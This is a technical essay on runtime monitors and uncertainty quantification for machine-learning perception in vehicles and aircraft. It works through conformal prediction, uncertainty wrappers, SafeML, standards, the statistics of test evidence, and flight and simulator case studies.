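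The guarantee depends on the calibration examples and the new input being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. Successive video frames are not exchangeable with examples from other drives, nor are winter streets with summer ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct answer, may fall short when the distribution shifts.

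Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 1% of the image regions the network classifies contain a person, sets that always contained only "background" would be right 99% of the time and miss every person. The developer can calibrate separately on images of people, so that the sets include "person" for 99% of those images, but this is also an average. The sets may do far worse on people in hooded coats unless the developer has anticipated such cases and collected enough examples.

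The coverage probability that conformal prediction guarantees is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a manufacturer sells cars with a predictor calibrated on just one of them. With 99 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%, standard theory implies that about 6% of calibration sets produce a predictor whose prediction sets contain the true value less than 85% of the time. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the individual predictor.

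*Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) tested conformal prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the best models of the time did not deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses would require. A developer can always meet a stricter guarantee by making the prediction sets larger, but a set that contains both "person" and "background" is always right and gives no basis for deciding whether to brake.

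#### Guarantees when conditions change

An adaptive version drops the assumption of exchangeability. After each error it makes the next sets larger, and after each success slightly smaller. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used it to predict whether simulated cars would come too close to an obstacle within five time steps. The update is

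δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ × (δ − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. They chose δ = 0.1 and a learning rate γ of 0.005.

This guarantee holds only on average over time. With the settings used, the share of errors over T steps is at most 0.1 + 21/T, which is 20.5% over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the tests, and 11% over 2,100 steps. The errors could all occur at the same sharp corner. In the test with five of the car's 21 lidar rays missing, the adaptive monitor predicted only 56% of the violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction, and reached 94% only after it was retrained on its own mistakes.

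The method also requires checking afterwards whether each prediction was right. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so it can check its prediction a few steps later. If a camera network misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects them, the monitor records the prediction as correct.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that estimates how likely an existing network is to be wrong in the current conditions. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea and illustrated it with traffic signs. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and accounts for three sources of uncertainty: the network's general error rate, the quality of the current input, and the chance that the network is being used outside its intended scope.

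For the pedestrian detector, a developer would build one as follows.

1. Choose factors that could affect the quality of the image, such as rain, darkness, distance and dirt on the lens, and a way to measure each, such as a rain sensor.
2. Run the network on labelled images and record whether each output is right.
3. Train a decision tree that uses the factors to divide the images into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "dry, daylight, under 15 metres".
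4. Count the errors in each group again on fresh data that represent the intended conditions, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. Add a check on scope, for example whether the car's GPS position is inside the permitted area.

On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's bound, q. A cautious way to combine q with s, the probability that the car is outside the scope, is to count every output outside the scope as wrong, which gives s + (1 − s) × q.

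The bound in step 4 makes the method attractive for a safety case. If a group has n independent test cases and no errors, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), where c is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, 200 error-free cases support a bound of 2.3%, and 50 support one of 8.8%. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) chose these minimum group sizes in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, so even with no errors, the smallest groups would have a substantial bound. The confidence level applies to each group separately, so with 20 independent groups at 99%, there is an 18% chance that at least one bound is too low.

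Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested a wrapper on pedestrian detection in the CARLA driving simulator. The network was YOLOv3, the pedestrians were up to 25 metres away, and the weather in the calibration and test data followed ten years of German records. With a decision tree, moving a pedestrian from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away can put the image in another group and change the estimate abruptly. To address this weakness, the researchers compared the ordinary tree with five smoother alternatives, including a random forest, which averages many trees.

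| Measure (lower is better) | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Variance left unresolved | 0.121 | 0.006 |
| Unreliability | 0.0007 | 0.113 |
| Part of unreliability due to overconfidence | below 0.000001 | 0.059 |

The tree was almost perfectly calibrated, but the total variance was 0.203, so it left about 60% unresolved. It gave honest average error rates for groups of images without separating most of the right outputs from the wrong ones. The forest's slightly better overall score came with much more overconfidence. (Part of the contrast may come from the calculation. A forest gives many images a value of their own, and if the calculation groups images by value, such tiny groups look well resolved and badly calibrated.)

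The medical test had a similar result with a far more accurate network. Jöckel and colleagues used networks to classify cells in blood samples from 100 healthy donors. For the network that identified lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, a basic wrapper had an unreliability of only 0.00016 but left 58% of the variance unresolved (0.0027 of 0.0047). The researchers did not build the scope check because all the samples came from the intended application.

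Both tests had plenty of data, but the data points were not all independent. The medical study's calibration set contained 2.3 million cells from just 33 people, and the pedestrian detector's 402,040 data points came from sequences of similar images. A bound calculated as if each cell or image were an independent trial will be too optimistic.

An assessor can read the decision tree and question it, and the rain sensor's data does not pass through the network. But if the developer did not include clothing as a factor, the man in the hooded coat gets the same low error bound as everyone else at that distance on a clear evening, and the bound may be far too low for him.

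### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) compares recent inputs with the training data and uses the difference to estimate how far to trust the network. Before release, the developer stores the statistical distribution of each input feature for each class. In operation, the monitor collects a batch of inputs, sorts them by the class the network assigns, and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system continues. If the result is unclear, the monitor collects more data, and if the distance is large, a person or a backup takes over.

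One of several possible measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let F(x) be the share of training values up to x, and G(x) the same share in the recent batch. The distance is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

If 10% of the training images but 55% of the recent ones are below a certain brightness, D is at least 0.45.

The first tests showed that this distance can be a poor guide to accuracy. Aslansefat and colleagues used a classifier that separates classes with a straight line on an artificial dataset whose two classes can't be separated that way. In the worst test, the classifier's accuracy was 51%, while SafeML's estimates ranged from 76% to 99% depending on the distance measure, apart from one measure that gave 15%. The estimates were much closer for several classifiers suited to the task. Comparing data cannot show that a classifier was bad from the start, so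 SafeML can only supplement ordinary performance tests.

The method also needed a threshold, and the original proposal gave no guidance on choosing one. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replaced the yes-or-no decision with a value between 0 and 1. They corrupted traffic sign images with artificial fog and frost, formed batches of 50 with more and more misclassified images, and fitted a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate. A developer could then set a stricter limit near schools, or use the value as the scope check in an uncertainty wrapper.

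In their test, a batch counted as bad if the network got more than half of its images wrong. The table gives the results for one distance measure, Cramér–von Mises, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

| Corruption in the test | Bad batches caught | Bad batches missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Two kinds of blur | 8 | 0 | 7 |

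The monitor still worked on new types of corruption, which is encouraging, but each test had only eight bad batches, and false alarms became more common. The published counts also call for caution, because those for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance imply 12 bad batches in the first test, not eight. At a stricter limit, with more bad batches to find, the new method caught 109 and missed 23, while the old fixed threshold for the same distance rejected none.

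Fraunhofer IESE's later demonstration, *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, applied the method to a person detector. Ten batches of familiar everyday photographs scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and ten batches of street scenes from another dataset scored between 0.43 and 0.47. The gap is clear, but an alarm set at 0.5 would not have gone off for any of the street scenes. The demonstration does not report how many people the detector missed in those scenes, so readers cannot tell whether their scores were too high or too low.

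SafeML is better suited to detecting a change in conditions than an individual error. At ten frames a second, a batch of 50 frames takes five seconds to collect, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres. One overlooked pedestrian would barely change the batch's statistics. Farhad and colleagues took their features from the network's last layer because raw pixels separated the data less well. Their monitor therefore misses whatever those features fail to capture.

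### DIN SPEC 92005 and AMLAS

In March 2024, DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, a specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning developed by a consortium. According to DIN's contents list, its requirements and recommendations cover subjects including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, situation awareness and integration into the system. The calibration metrics appear only in an informative annex.

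The specification sets no acceptance values for a pedestrian monitor. According to DIN's scope statement, the specification does not set requirements for the uncertainty criteria that safety functions need, "such as for the detection of persons in a hazardous area", or for those that assistance systems need. A developer can therefore cite it to support how they produced and checked an estimate, but not to show that the estimate is good enough.

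Michael Kläs, who co-wrote the paper that introduced wrappers, was deputy chairman of the consortium behind the document, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. The document also includes wrappers among its examples of how to meet its requirements. A wrapper's compliance with those requirements is therefore weaker support than it would be if the two had separate origins, though this does not make the requirements wrong.

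AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is free guidance from the University of York (Hawkins et al., 2021). It covers six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and gives a safety argument pattern for each. Developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the learned component, justify those requirements, and verify the component on data not used in development. At deployment, they design the wider system to stay safe despite the component's expected errors. An uncertainty monitor could be part of that design, but AMLAS, like ISO/PAS 8800, leaves developers to set the acceptance values.

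The developer has to derive those values from the vehicle's risk target. In the earlier example under ISO 21448, the monitor and fallback had to avert at least 80% of the network's dangerous misses. That figure sets a minimum for detection coverage at the chosen alarm threshold, but it doesn't determine a value for the ECE.

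## How much test evidence does a claimed risk reduction need?

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor flags at least 99% of a network's hazardous errors, a developer needs to test it on 299 independent hazardous errors and get a timely alarm for every one. A good network makes hazardous errors so rarely that collecting 299 on the road could take three million hours. The developer also needs evidence that the fallback works, because an alarm alone does not prevent harm.

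### The residual rate

Let λ be the rate of hazardous errors, c the detection coverage, and m the chance that the fallback prevents harm after a timely alarm. The monitor flags a share c of the errors, and the fallback deals with a share m of those. Together they avert c × m, which leaves

residual rate = λ × (1 − c × m)

Suppose the network makes one hazardous error in 10,000 hours, the monitor flags 99% of them, and the fallback works 95% of the time. Then c × m is 0.9405, and the residual rate is

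10⁻⁴ × (1 − 0.9405) = 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

If the target is 10⁻⁶, the vehicle misses it by a factor of about six. A better monitor would hardly help, because the fallback fails one time in 20, so even a perfect monitor would leave 5 × 10⁻⁶. To meet the target, c × m has to reach 0.99, which is just possible if each is 99.5%.

The value of m has to be estimated from tests in the conditions in which alarms occur. A fallback that stops the car 99% of the time on a dry track may stop it less often in the fog that set off the alarm.

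### Counting hazardous errors

If a monitor's true coverage is c₀, the chance that it flags n independent errors in a row is c₀ⁿ. The developer chooses n so that this chance is at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c₀)

A run of that length with no misses supports 95% confidence that coverage is at least c₀. A similar calculation allows for one miss.

| Coverage claimed | Errors needed, no misses | Errors needed, one miss |
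|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a monitor with a true coverage of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 299 errors.

The developer has to fix the test plan in advance. Suppose the developer intends to stop at 299 errors but will continue to 473 if the monitor misses one. A monitor with exactly 99% coverage then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6% and lowers the confidence in the claim from 95% to about 92%.

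Repairing the monitor after a miss causes a related problem, because the team will want to discard the old results and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recalls a result by Littlewood and Wright on software tests of this kind. They found it more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing. If the monitor missed the 50th error, the one-miss rule would require 423 more errors, against 299 for a fresh start. (After a late miss the simple rule can require fewer than 299, so a cautious assessor would take the larger number.)

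If hazardous errors occur once in 10,000 hours, collecting 299 of them in ordinary driving takes about three million hours, or about four years for a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving two hours a day. A monitor that catches 99% of these errors reduces their rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the ISO 21448 formula for validation targets gives the same three million hours for testing that lower rate directly. A separate test of the monitor therefore saves time only if the developer can produce errors faster than ordinary driving does.

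### A guarantee from fewer errors

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, ask whether 30 dangerous situations could be enough to guarantee that a warning system misses at most 5% of such situations. For a fixed system, 30 are not enough. Even if the system flags all 30, the result supports that claim with only 79% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would take 59 situations with no misses.

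A monitor can use known dangerous situations to set its alarm threshold. In one driving test, a model predicts where the surrounding traffic will move, and a score measures how close it will come, so a low score means danger. If the system alarms at every score up to the highest among M known dangerous situations, it misses a new dangerous situation only when the new score is higher than all M. If every order of the M + 1 scores is equally likely, the chance of a miss is 1/(M + 1), so 99 examples give a miss rate of 1%. Most of the experiments used about 50 dangerous examples. The observed miss rates stayed within the guaranteed limit, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations caused an alarm.

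Like other conformal guarantees, the 1% is only an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the chance that the finished system misses more than 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 examples, the same number as before. The smaller set is enough for someone who accepts the average, but an assessor has to approve one particular monitor.

Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such danger, but offers less to a company with a large fleet, because failures may be correlated. They found little correlation in two driving datasets. However, all cars with the same software share one threshold, so if it is among the unlucky 37%, the whole fleet is affected.

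### Producing errors on purpose

Developers can stage rare situations on a test track. In an example from BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues stage 1,000 runs of a scene in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane. For each run, they randomly draw conditions such as the vehicle's position and angle from distributions learned from customers' cars. They also record the raw sensor data so they can run later software on the same scenes.

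For the pedestrian monitor, a team could stage encounters with dummies in winter coats and keep the runs in which the network misses the dummy. If it misses one in 100, collecting 299 misses takes about 30,000 runs. The team could collect them faster in simulation or by using harder scenes, with thicker fog or darker clothes.

But the residual-rate formula requires the monitor's coverage of errors that occur in service, and induced errors may be easier to detect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a vision-based aircraft landing system on artificially corrupted images. The out-of-distribution monitor was highly active for most kinds of corruption, and it may reject images that the network handles well. A developer who induces every error with artificial fog will therefore overestimate such a monitor's coverage, because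 it may miss errors in clear images, such as when the network fails to detect a person.

One correction is to measure coverage separately for each cause of error and weight the results by how common each cause is in service. The weights are hard to estimate because 100,000 hours of driving would produce only about ten errors.

A developer can avoid using the weights by showing that coverage is high enough for every cause, because the average cannot be lower than the lowest value, but this takes more data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) calculates a confidence interval for a detector's performance in each operating condition and divides the permitted chance of a wrong interval among the conditions. With ten conditions and 95% confidence overall, each condition is allowed a 0.5% chance. Showing 99% coverage then takes 528 errors with none missed in each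 condition, or 5,280 in total.

Sorting the errors can also be difficult. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that it may be uncertain whether a situation belongs to a context such as rain or night. It also notes that existing runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint but do not quantify confidence in a failure probability.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies. That is a sensible minimum, but testing against those threats, however extensively, gives no coverage figure for threats the analysis missed.

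### Why frames are not independent

At ten frames a second, a camera takes 30 pictures of a pedestrian in three seconds, all showing the same coat in the same light. If the monitor flags either all 30 frames of an encounter or none, ten such encounters provide only ten independent trials, even though they contain 300 frames. Ten successes support a claim of a 99% success rate with a confidence of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, which is less than 10%. With 300 independent successes, the confidence would be about 95%.

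Usually the dependence is only partial. With n frames in total, k frames per encounter and a correlation ρ between the results for two frames of the same encounter, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 300 frames, 30 per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 19.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) bases its statistical guarantees on whole episodes. Its monitor estimates from camera images how safely a system is meeting its requirements. The stronger guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, the estimate will not be too optimistic at any valid moment of a new episode. The weaker one covers only a single moment picked at random. A monitor that was too optimistic only in the last second of every 100-second drive would satisfy the weaker guarantee at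 99% but fail the stronger one on every drive. The weaker guarantee is therefore not enough when a collision could happen in that second.

For the pedestrian monitor, each encounter should count as one trial, which succeeds if the alarm comes early enough for the vehicle to stop. A hundred encounters staged on the same street on the same evening are weaker evidence than a hundred in different towns, because they may not be independent.

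### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor misses 1% of the images that should trigger an alarm. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail in 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of encounters, or one in 100,000.

However, the monitor's 1% miss rate may not apply to the images in which the network misses a pedestrian. Suppose the monitor was tested on 10,000 dark, blurred or unfamiliar images, and the network missed a pedestrian in 100 of them. The monitor failed to flag 100 images, including 50 of the network's 100 misses. Its overall miss rate is 1%, but it misses half of the hazardous errors. The network and monitor would then both fail in 10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, or one in 2,000, which is 50 times the first estimate.

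A developer can discover a dependence this strong with few test errors, because a monitor that misses half of the hazardous errors has about a one-in-a-million chance of flagging 20 in a row. But distinguishing 98% coverage from 99% takes hundreds of errors.

Researchers on software reliability have long warned against multiplying. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, state that engineers cannot assume independent failures between two software channels. They describe one exception, for a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Let p be the first channel's failure probability and q the probability that the second channel is imperfect. Even if an imperfect second channel failed every time the first one did, the system would fail with a probability of at most

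p × q

If p is 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel has a fault, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby, in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, extend this kind of analysis to monitored architectures proposed for aircraft. They also address the possibility that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels depend on each other.

The exception might apply to a program that compares a drone's height with a threshold. It doesn't help with an uncertainty monitor that is known to miss some errors, because q is then 1 and the limit is just the network's own failure probability. The network and the monitor can't swap roles either. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers it unlikely that a neural network could reach "possible perfection", because there are so many ways to attack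 one. A developer with two imperfect components therefore has to measure how often they fail together.

A monitor's measured effectiveness can go out of date when the network improves. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor. Training the controller could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the vehicle less safe while making the controller safer on its own.

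An invented example shows how this can happen. The old network makes 100 hazardous errors over a certain distance, and the monitor misses five. Retraining removes 80 errors, all of a kind that the monitor used to catch. Coverage drops from 95% to 75%, but the vehicle is no more dangerous, because five errors still get through. If retraining also introduces three new errors that the monitor misses, in place of three that it caught, eight get through. The vehicle is then 60% more dangerous, even though the network makes a fifth as many errors as before. The developer therefore has to measure coverage again on the new network's errors, which are harder to collect because they are rarer.

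### Estimating the network's own error rate

The formula also needs a value for λ. EASA proposes a conservative estimate that uses an upper bound on the generalisation gap, and it expected the research project MLEAP to refine the method. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP, whose final report is EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The table shows the range of four such bounds after training.

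| Network's task | Parameters | Bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance for drones | about 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 7 or 15 contains no information. Before training, the bounds for the two large networks were looser still. In theory, tight bounds would take more than a billion training examples. (The report prints the number as "109", evidently 10⁹ with the superscript lost.)

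The drone network did much better because it is small and learns from a very large set of tables that already contain the right answers. Even for this network, a tight bound on the average error does not guarantee the right manoeuvre. The network estimates a cost for each manoeuvre, and the system chooses the one with the lowest cost. When two costs differ by only 1%, a small error can reverse the choice.

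Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call the bounds for deep networks "inconclusive" in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary. They also found no tool that directly measures whether a dataset is complete and representative, so experts still have to judge this. These are the contractors' findings and do not bind EASA.

A developer can still estimate the error rate with a separate test set. If the network makes no dangerous errors on 2,995 independent new images, the developer can be 95% confident that its dangerous error rate is below 0.1%, whether it has 13,000 parameters or 310 million. But 0.1% of images is far above one error in 10,000 hours, because a camera running at ten frames a second takes 360 million images in that time.

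The result also holds only for inputs like those in the test. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that performance guarantees require operational data to fit the distribution identified during development. A monitor that checks this fit supports both the estimate of λ and the coverage figure, and both may be wrong if it fails to detect a shift.

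MLEAP recommends adding other evidence, such as simulation, statistical comparisons of models and an analysis of the remaining errors. It also lists conformal prediction but warns that the method is not enough to assess generalisation. The project examined uncertainty quantification and conformal prediction only briefly and concluded that linking them to generalisation guarantees needs further work.

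### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that rejects every input would pass any coverage test. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* uses this case to show that safety cannot be the only goal, because the monitored network would be safe but perform badly. The developer therefore has to measure false alarms at the same threshold as coverage.

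At ten frames a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of frames produces 360 false alarms an hour. If the network makes one hazardous error in 10,000 hours, there are 3.6 million false alarms for each hazardous error.

Needless fallbacks can also cause harm. If false alarms occur at a rate f and each has a chance h of causing harm, the total becomes

λ × (1 − c × m) + f × h

Suppose one needless emergency stop in 1,000 injures somebody. To keep this second term alone below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the monitor may raise at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million frames. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets out a similar balance for a learned sign detector. Its fault tree divides the detector's malfunctions into failures to confirm a sign and false confirmations. These are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add, and a developer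 who ignores either one underestimates the total.

Requiring three alarms in a row filters out isolated false alarms, but a reflection that triggers a false alarm will probably do so for several frames. If frames were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be one in a million, and such a sequence would occur about once in 28 hours. If false alarms instead come in bursts of ten, the 360 an hour form 36 bursts, and each burst passes the filter. The rule also delays real alarms by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

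Having too few hazardous examples also leads to more false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system of their type has T hazardous examples and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, its false alarm rate in safe situations is at least 1 − (1 + T) × ε. With 30 examples and a guaranteed miss rate of at most 1%, the false alarm rate is at least 69%.

When a monitor makes repeated checks, the limit on its false-alarm probability needs to cover the whole journey. At ten independent checks a second, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 95% in half a minute. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the probability of any false alarm during a run of fixed maximum length. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function used to show that a system stays out of unsafe states,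 and the monitor checks whether a learned certificate still holds. In simulations with valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit even from the worst of the tested starting states. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a developer would still need test data containing hazardous errors to measure how often the monitor misses them.

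## Have real monitors met these demands?

Published monitors have met some of these demands, mainly those on defining operating limits and checking them. Few tests measure detection coverage, which a numerical claim needs. Reported figures that look strong often depend on how the researchers defined an error or chose the test conditions.

### Flight tests of a person detector

An air taxi must not land while people are standing on its landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) of a neural network for detecting people in images from a downward-facing camera. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people. In October 2022, the drone made twelve flights near Cochstedt, Germany, and recorded 6,993 images.

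The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a virtual boundary on the airfield. The team set these limits from the training data and engineering judgement, and a separate sub-monitor checked each one. Another monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and edges of each image. A software switch treated the network's output as trustworthy only if no monitor detected a problem.

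The team deliberately took six of the flights outside the ODD by flying the drone too high, too low or too fast, or with its camera tilted by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins.

| | All flights | Within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

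These figures give a rough idea of how many misses the limits excluded. Over all flights, the network found about 349 mannequins and missed 335. It cannot have found more than 349 inside the ODD, so with a recall of 0.87 it missed at most 52 there. At least 283 of the 335 misses, or 84%, therefore happened outside the ODD.

An air taxi developer could not claim 84% detection coverage from these flights, because half of them deliberately broke the limits and an air taxi in service would stay within them nearly all the time. The sub-monitors raise no alarms within the limits, but the network still misses 13% of the mannequins in each image. An uncertainty monitor would have to catch those misses, and the flights did not test one.

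The last flight tested the image checks. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure fell. It never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the others, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The test covered only one kind of blur at one strength, and a thin smear of grease might well give a value in between. The study has no detection or false-alarm rate for the monitor as a whole.

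The tests best support EASA's objective EXP-05, on monitoring whether inputs are within the ODD. The design also includes a warning light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds, which fit the objective on telling the pilot about unsafe conditions in time. The evidence for safety risk mitigation is weaker. The planned fallback is a human pilot, but the team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights do not show that the handover works.

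Torens and colleagues also ask whether a system may use the network again after returning to its ODD. EASA's guidance tells applicants to passivate a faulty component but leaves this question open. If one alarm disabled the network for the rest of the flight, a gust that tilted the camera by 11 degrees would end the automatic landing.

Simple limits like these are easier to credit than a general novelty detector. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that a developer can measure how often an advanced detector raises false alarms, but not what share of all out-of-scope inputs it recognises, because no dataset represents everything outside the intended scope. For a location check, the developer can estimate that share. If half of all out-of-scope use consists of driving outside Germany, and the car recognises 99%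 of those cases, the check detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. The estimate of one half may rest partly on expert opinion, but an assessor can see it and dispute it.

### EASA's study of traffic detection

EASA's objectives draw partly on CoDANN II, its joint project with Daedalean from July 2020 to May 2021. The project's example was a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues addressed four subjects that an earlier project had left for further work: recognising out-of-distribution inputs, estimating and validating uncertainty, combining the network with a conventional tracker, and dividing assurance levels between the network and other components.

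The tracker shows why the uncertainty needs validating. A tracker combines its own prediction of where the other aircraft should be with the network's latest measurement, and it usually gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If σ_t is the tracker's uncertainty and σ_n the network's, the standard weight for the network is

w = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_n²)

Suppose the tracker's estimate has an uncertainty of 2 degrees and the network outputs an uncertainty of 1 degree. The network's measurement then gets a weight of 4/5. If the network's real uncertainty is 4 degrees, the weight should be 1/5. An overconfident estimate therefore does harm even without an alarm threshold, because it pulls the track towards a bad measurement.

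In the study's safety assessment, out-of-distribution detection is used only to check that the network's measured performance still applies. This is a more modest task than detecting individual errors, and it fits the monitoring objectives EASA later wrote. The study is background to those objectives. According to its disclaimer, nothing in it creates expectations about any future certification or approval.

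### Following a runway centreline

NASA's Ames Research Center developed a monitor for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports tests of the monitor in the flight simulator X-Plane.

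They first used simulated runs to find out where the system fails, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then used the results to set many of the limits in a list of 28 conditions for the monitor to check. Three examples show the range:

- **Time of day.** The network had trained only on images from nine in the morning. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. The monitor therefore permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., although performance already drops after 2 p.m.
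- **Dirt on the lens.** One network did better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. A second network did worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when dirt appears in a critical area.
- **Drift.** The monitor objects if the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and has pointed further right for more than ten seconds.

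The time limit is the easiest to defend because the clock runs independently of the network. The drift check is weaker because it relies on the network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. If the network places the aircraft on the left when it is on the right, the monitor has no basis for flagging the error.

The design by He and Schumann largely follows ASTM F3269, with conventional monitoring software and a conventional fallback. They add the option of switching to another network before using the fallback, and they treat that network's output as assured because the monitor has checked the conditions in which it performs well. F3269 does not support this step, because it requires the recovery function itself to be assured, and good results in a simulator do not make a neural network assured. Switching networks can keep the aircraft taxiing more often, but the safety claim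 has to rest on the conventional fallback.

He and Schumann connect their conditions to EASA's objectives on safety risk mitigation. They give good reasons for choosing those conditions, but no figures for how often the monitor detects a failure or raises a false alarm, so an applicant could not use their analysis to claim a lower failure probability.

### A monitor that learns from degraded images

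In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York trained one network to detect when another is unreliable. The monitored network reads speed limits from small images of German traffic signs and is correct on 98% of clear images.

The researchers took 4,110 test images and added artificial haze and blur, each at five levels including none. This gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each combination and sorted the combinations into three groups:

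| Accuracy of the sign reader | Vehicle's response | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| at least 70% | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Lower top speed | 7 |
| below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

The monitor then learned to identify which group an image belonged to. It was right for 92% of 20,550 test images, whereas always answering "normal driving" would have been right for about 60%.

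However, the test was easy. The researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so copies of the same sign could appear in both, and every level of haze and blur in the test had also appeared in training. The 92% accuracy does not show how the monitor would perform at an intermediate level of haze, let alone in real fog. Overall accuracy also does not distinguish unnecessary stops from failures to stop, and only failures to stop leave the sign reader's errors uncaught.

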